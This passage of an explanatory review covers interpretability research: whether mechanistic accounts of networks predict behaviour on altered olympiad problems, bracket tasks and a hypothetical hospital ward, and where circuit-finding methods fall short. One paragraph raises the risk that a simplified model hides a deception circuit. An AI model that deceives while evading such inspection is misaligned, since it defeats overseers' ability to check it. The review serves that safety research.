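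Some activations in earlier layers strongly affected the answer but predicted its correctness poorly, so causal relevance isn't enough by itself. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these activations easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. On familiar multiple-choice questions, confidence predicted correctness slightly better than counterfactual simulation did. A question about law and one about algebra may share little beyond the final step of picking an option, so the known mechanism covers only a small part of the computation.

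This is good evidence that an account of a network's mechanism can predict its behaviour under shift, at least for tasks that researchers already understand fairly well. But the mechanisms are algorithms for answering questions. The shifts changed wording, symbols and irrelevant details, so none of them tested whether the network represents what would happen if someone intervened in the world.

### The olympiad challenge

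The AIMO Interpretability Challenge extends this kind of prediction to much harder problems. Štefánik and colleagues give entrants an olympiad problem and a language model that solves it. Entrants use the model's activations or any other measurements to predict whether it will also solve altered versions. Some alterations only reword the problem, rename its variables, or add typos or irrelevant details. Others use expert knowledge to make the problem misleading or impossible to solve.

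Štefánik and colleagues tested two simple methods on one eight-billion-parameter model. A probe was right 58 percent of the time, varying by about 8 points, and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69 percent of the time, varying by about 10 points. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so the advantage over guessing is uncertain, especially for the probe.

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, a report by one team of entrants (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026), casts more doubt on the probe. It points out that the probe's score came from whichever layer worked best, and if someone tries enough layers, one will do well by luck. Accuracy averaged 50.1 percent over all layers, and it was about 55 percent when Ishraq and colleagues chose the layer without using the test cases.

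They also report that the organisers label a model robust on a problem if no type of alteration lowers its accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and non-robust if any type lowers it by at least 25. Cases in between are left out. Whenever two of the four smaller models had labels for the same problem, the labels agreed (20 of 20 pairs). An entrant could therefore do well by working out which problems are fragile, without learning anything about how the models differ.

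Ishraq and colleagues took this approach, training linear probes to predict how long a reference model would reason about a problem. They predicted that models would be robust on the easier problems, and were right in 28 of 34 labelled cases. A method based only on problem length was right in 24, and always giving the same answer for each model was right in 18. However, they had used the same cases to decide that easier problems should count as robust. On the organisers' hidden validation cases, their method improved only slightly on constant answers, getting 10 rather than 9 of 14 right for small models, and 14 rather than 12 of 21 in the track that included a larger model.

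Further tests suggest that the probe had not found a mechanism for robust reasoning. Pushing one model's activations in the direction the probe associated with longer reasoning did not change how long the model reasoned, although Ishraq and colleagues tried only one layer and one strength. On a second set of maths problems, the relationship reversed, and easier problems were *less* likely to be robust. A hospital that relied on a predictor like this could get wrong advice for a new group of patients.

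The labels may mostly reflect whether a model checks a problem's premises. In a small sample of olympiad problems, the most common reason for a non-robust label was an added premise that contradicted the rest of the problem. When Ishraq and colleagues gave one of the models similar contradictions, it failed to point them out in any of 274 attempts, and in 44 percent it returned the answer to the original problem. A model could have a sound method for solving the original problem and still miss a contradiction added later, so a non-robust label does not show that its first answer came from a shortcut.

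The challenge would test interpretability more directly if it compared models that differ in robustness on the same problem. Its website describes such a format, in which entrants identify the robust model in a pair. The organisers scheduled the final results for December 2026.

### Explanations that fail outside familiar data

Researchers usually have to simplify a network to understand it, so an account that fits every familiar input can still give wrong predictions on unfamiliar ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested what such simplifications lose. They trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 different types, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the vectors that determine where the second layer attends, and ran the simplified network in place of the original.

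With only four dimensions left, the stand-in made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns the original was almost perfect, but the stand-in often disagreed with it. The removed dimensions evidently mattered there, and someone who studied only the stand-in would have underestimated how well the network generalized.

A different simplification, which made the network direct all its attention to a single position, caused the opposite error. It closely matched the original network except on brackets nested more deeply than in training. On those brackets, the original was about 75 percent accurate and the simplified version did slightly better, so a researcher relying on it would have overestimated the network. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that completed computer code when they moved from Java to other programming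 languages.

The same issue affects newer methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, how closely its output matches the full network's when they replace everything outside the circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits of equal size and tests whether the more faithful one also behaves better on held-out tests. For four automatic methods of finding circuits, the more faithful circuit did worse in 13 to 24 percent of pairs. For one of the methods, that share rose from 24 to 46 percent, close to chance, when the replacements were average values instead of values from other inputs.

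The circuit that researchers find also depends on the examples they use to find it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing those examples with others that have the same meaning can produce a substantially different circuit. For example, a researcher might find one circuit using a set of patient records and another using a reworded set. These two accounts of the same network may lead to different predictions for a new ward.

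For safety, the most worrying case is an incomplete account. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) asks whether a language model is safe if researchers find no circuit for deception in a simplified version of it. Friedman and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because a simplification can match a network on every familiar input and still omit something that affects the network's behaviour on new inputs.

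### The circularity objection

Richens and colleagues object to the way researchers confirm that a network represents its environment, for example by editing the Othello network's internal representation of the board and checking that its moves change to match. They argue that requiring this consistency amounts to assuming the agent has low regret under interventions. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, that is practically the same as assuming it has a causal model. Using consistency to show that an agent has a world model therefore risks circular reasoning.

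One reply is that researchers measure the consistency, so they don't have to assume it. The edits to the Othello network could have had no effect or made its moves random. An argument is circular if we must accept its conclusion before we can accept its evidence, but anyone can count how many of the network's moves are legal on the edited board without accepting the conclusion first.

The objection is stronger when researchers also use consistency to locate a representation, as Huang and colleagues did. A powerful enough search can make swaps work even in the random networks that Sutter and colleagues tested. This risk was lower for Huang and colleagues because they searched only for linear directions.

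Another reply is that the theorem's interventions change the environment, while the experiments' interventions change activations. Suppose the hospital network estimates infection purely from fever and then chooses a treatment. If a researcher changes its estimate from "healthy" to "infected", it will treat the patient, which is a consistent response. But on the drugged ward, the network will estimate that most patients are healthy because they have no fever, and leave them untreated, so it has high regret under an intervention on the ward even though it responds consistently to edits.

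This weakens the charge of circularity, because a network can pass the editing test without having a causal model. Passing the test therefore shows only that the network represents and uses a variable. To show that it also represents the effect of infection on fever, researchers would need to edit whatever supposedly encodes that effect, or test the network on a ward where the effect matters.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that one variation of their theorem rests on a similar assumption, that the agent has a world model. If the agent acts almost optimally according to that model, their procedure recovers it, even if the model is inaccurate.

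### What passed and failed predictions show

A successful prediction supports an account only if rival accounts predicted something else. Take the original ward again, with 60 percent of patients infected and fever in 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. Suppose the fever drug works on only some of the patients who would otherwise have a fever. If it suppresses a share *s* of fevers, a patient without a fever is more likely than not to have an infection when

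0.06 + 0.54s > 0.36 + 0.04s

which means when *s* is above 0.6. A network that uses the causal model should switch from treating only patients with a fever to treating everyone at that point. The table compares it with two simpler accounts.

| Account of the network | No drug | Drug suppresses half of fevers | Drug suppresses all fevers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the causal model | Treats patients with fever | Treats patients with fever | Treats everyone |
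| Always relies on fever | Treats patients with fever | Treats patients with fever | Treats nobody |
| Treats everyone if there is a drug | Treats patients with fever | Treats everyone | Treats everyone |

The two drugged wards together can rule out both rivals, though neither can alone. Predicting a mistake can be just as informative. If a researcher predicts that the network will treat nobody when the drug suppresses all fevers, and the network then treats nobody, that is good evidence that it relies on fever. Li and colleagues mention a real example in which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) inspected a language model's attention patterns, proposed a specific way to make it fail, and used the failure to support their account.

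Even if the network switches at exactly 60 percent, it might have stored that number as a rule instead of calculating it. Researchers could test this by combining the shift with an edit to the network's activations. If the network calculates the switching point from an infection rate held in those activations, lowering that rate from 60 to 55 percent should move the switch to about 78 percent of fevers, whereas a stored rule would keep it at 60. Confirming the predicted move would support a claim about representation that the network's choice alone cannot support.

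A failed prediction is harder to interpret. The account may be wrong, or it may be right about familiar inputs but not about new ones. Some of Li and colleagues' single-layer networks switched to a cruder rule on unfamiliar strings, so an accurate description of their behaviour on familiar strings would have given the wrong prediction. The right mechanism can also receive a bad input, as when the taxi network lost track of its location and made a move that would have been legal somewhere else.

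Chance can also make a prediction appear to fail. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another. Two estimates of the same circuit's faithfulness could differ by a median of 5.6 percentage points just because they used different test examples. The paper therefore counts a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall exceeds this kind of variation. It concludes that two versions of a task use different mechanisms only if neither circuit works on the other version.

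Researchers can often find out what went wrong by examining the activations on the new inputs. If the hospital network fails on the drugged ward, they could set its estimate of infection to the correct value and see whether it then chooses the right treatment. If it does, the later steps probably work as described, and the fault lies in how the network estimates infection. If it doesn't, the account of those steps does not hold on that ward, even if it fits ordinary patients well.
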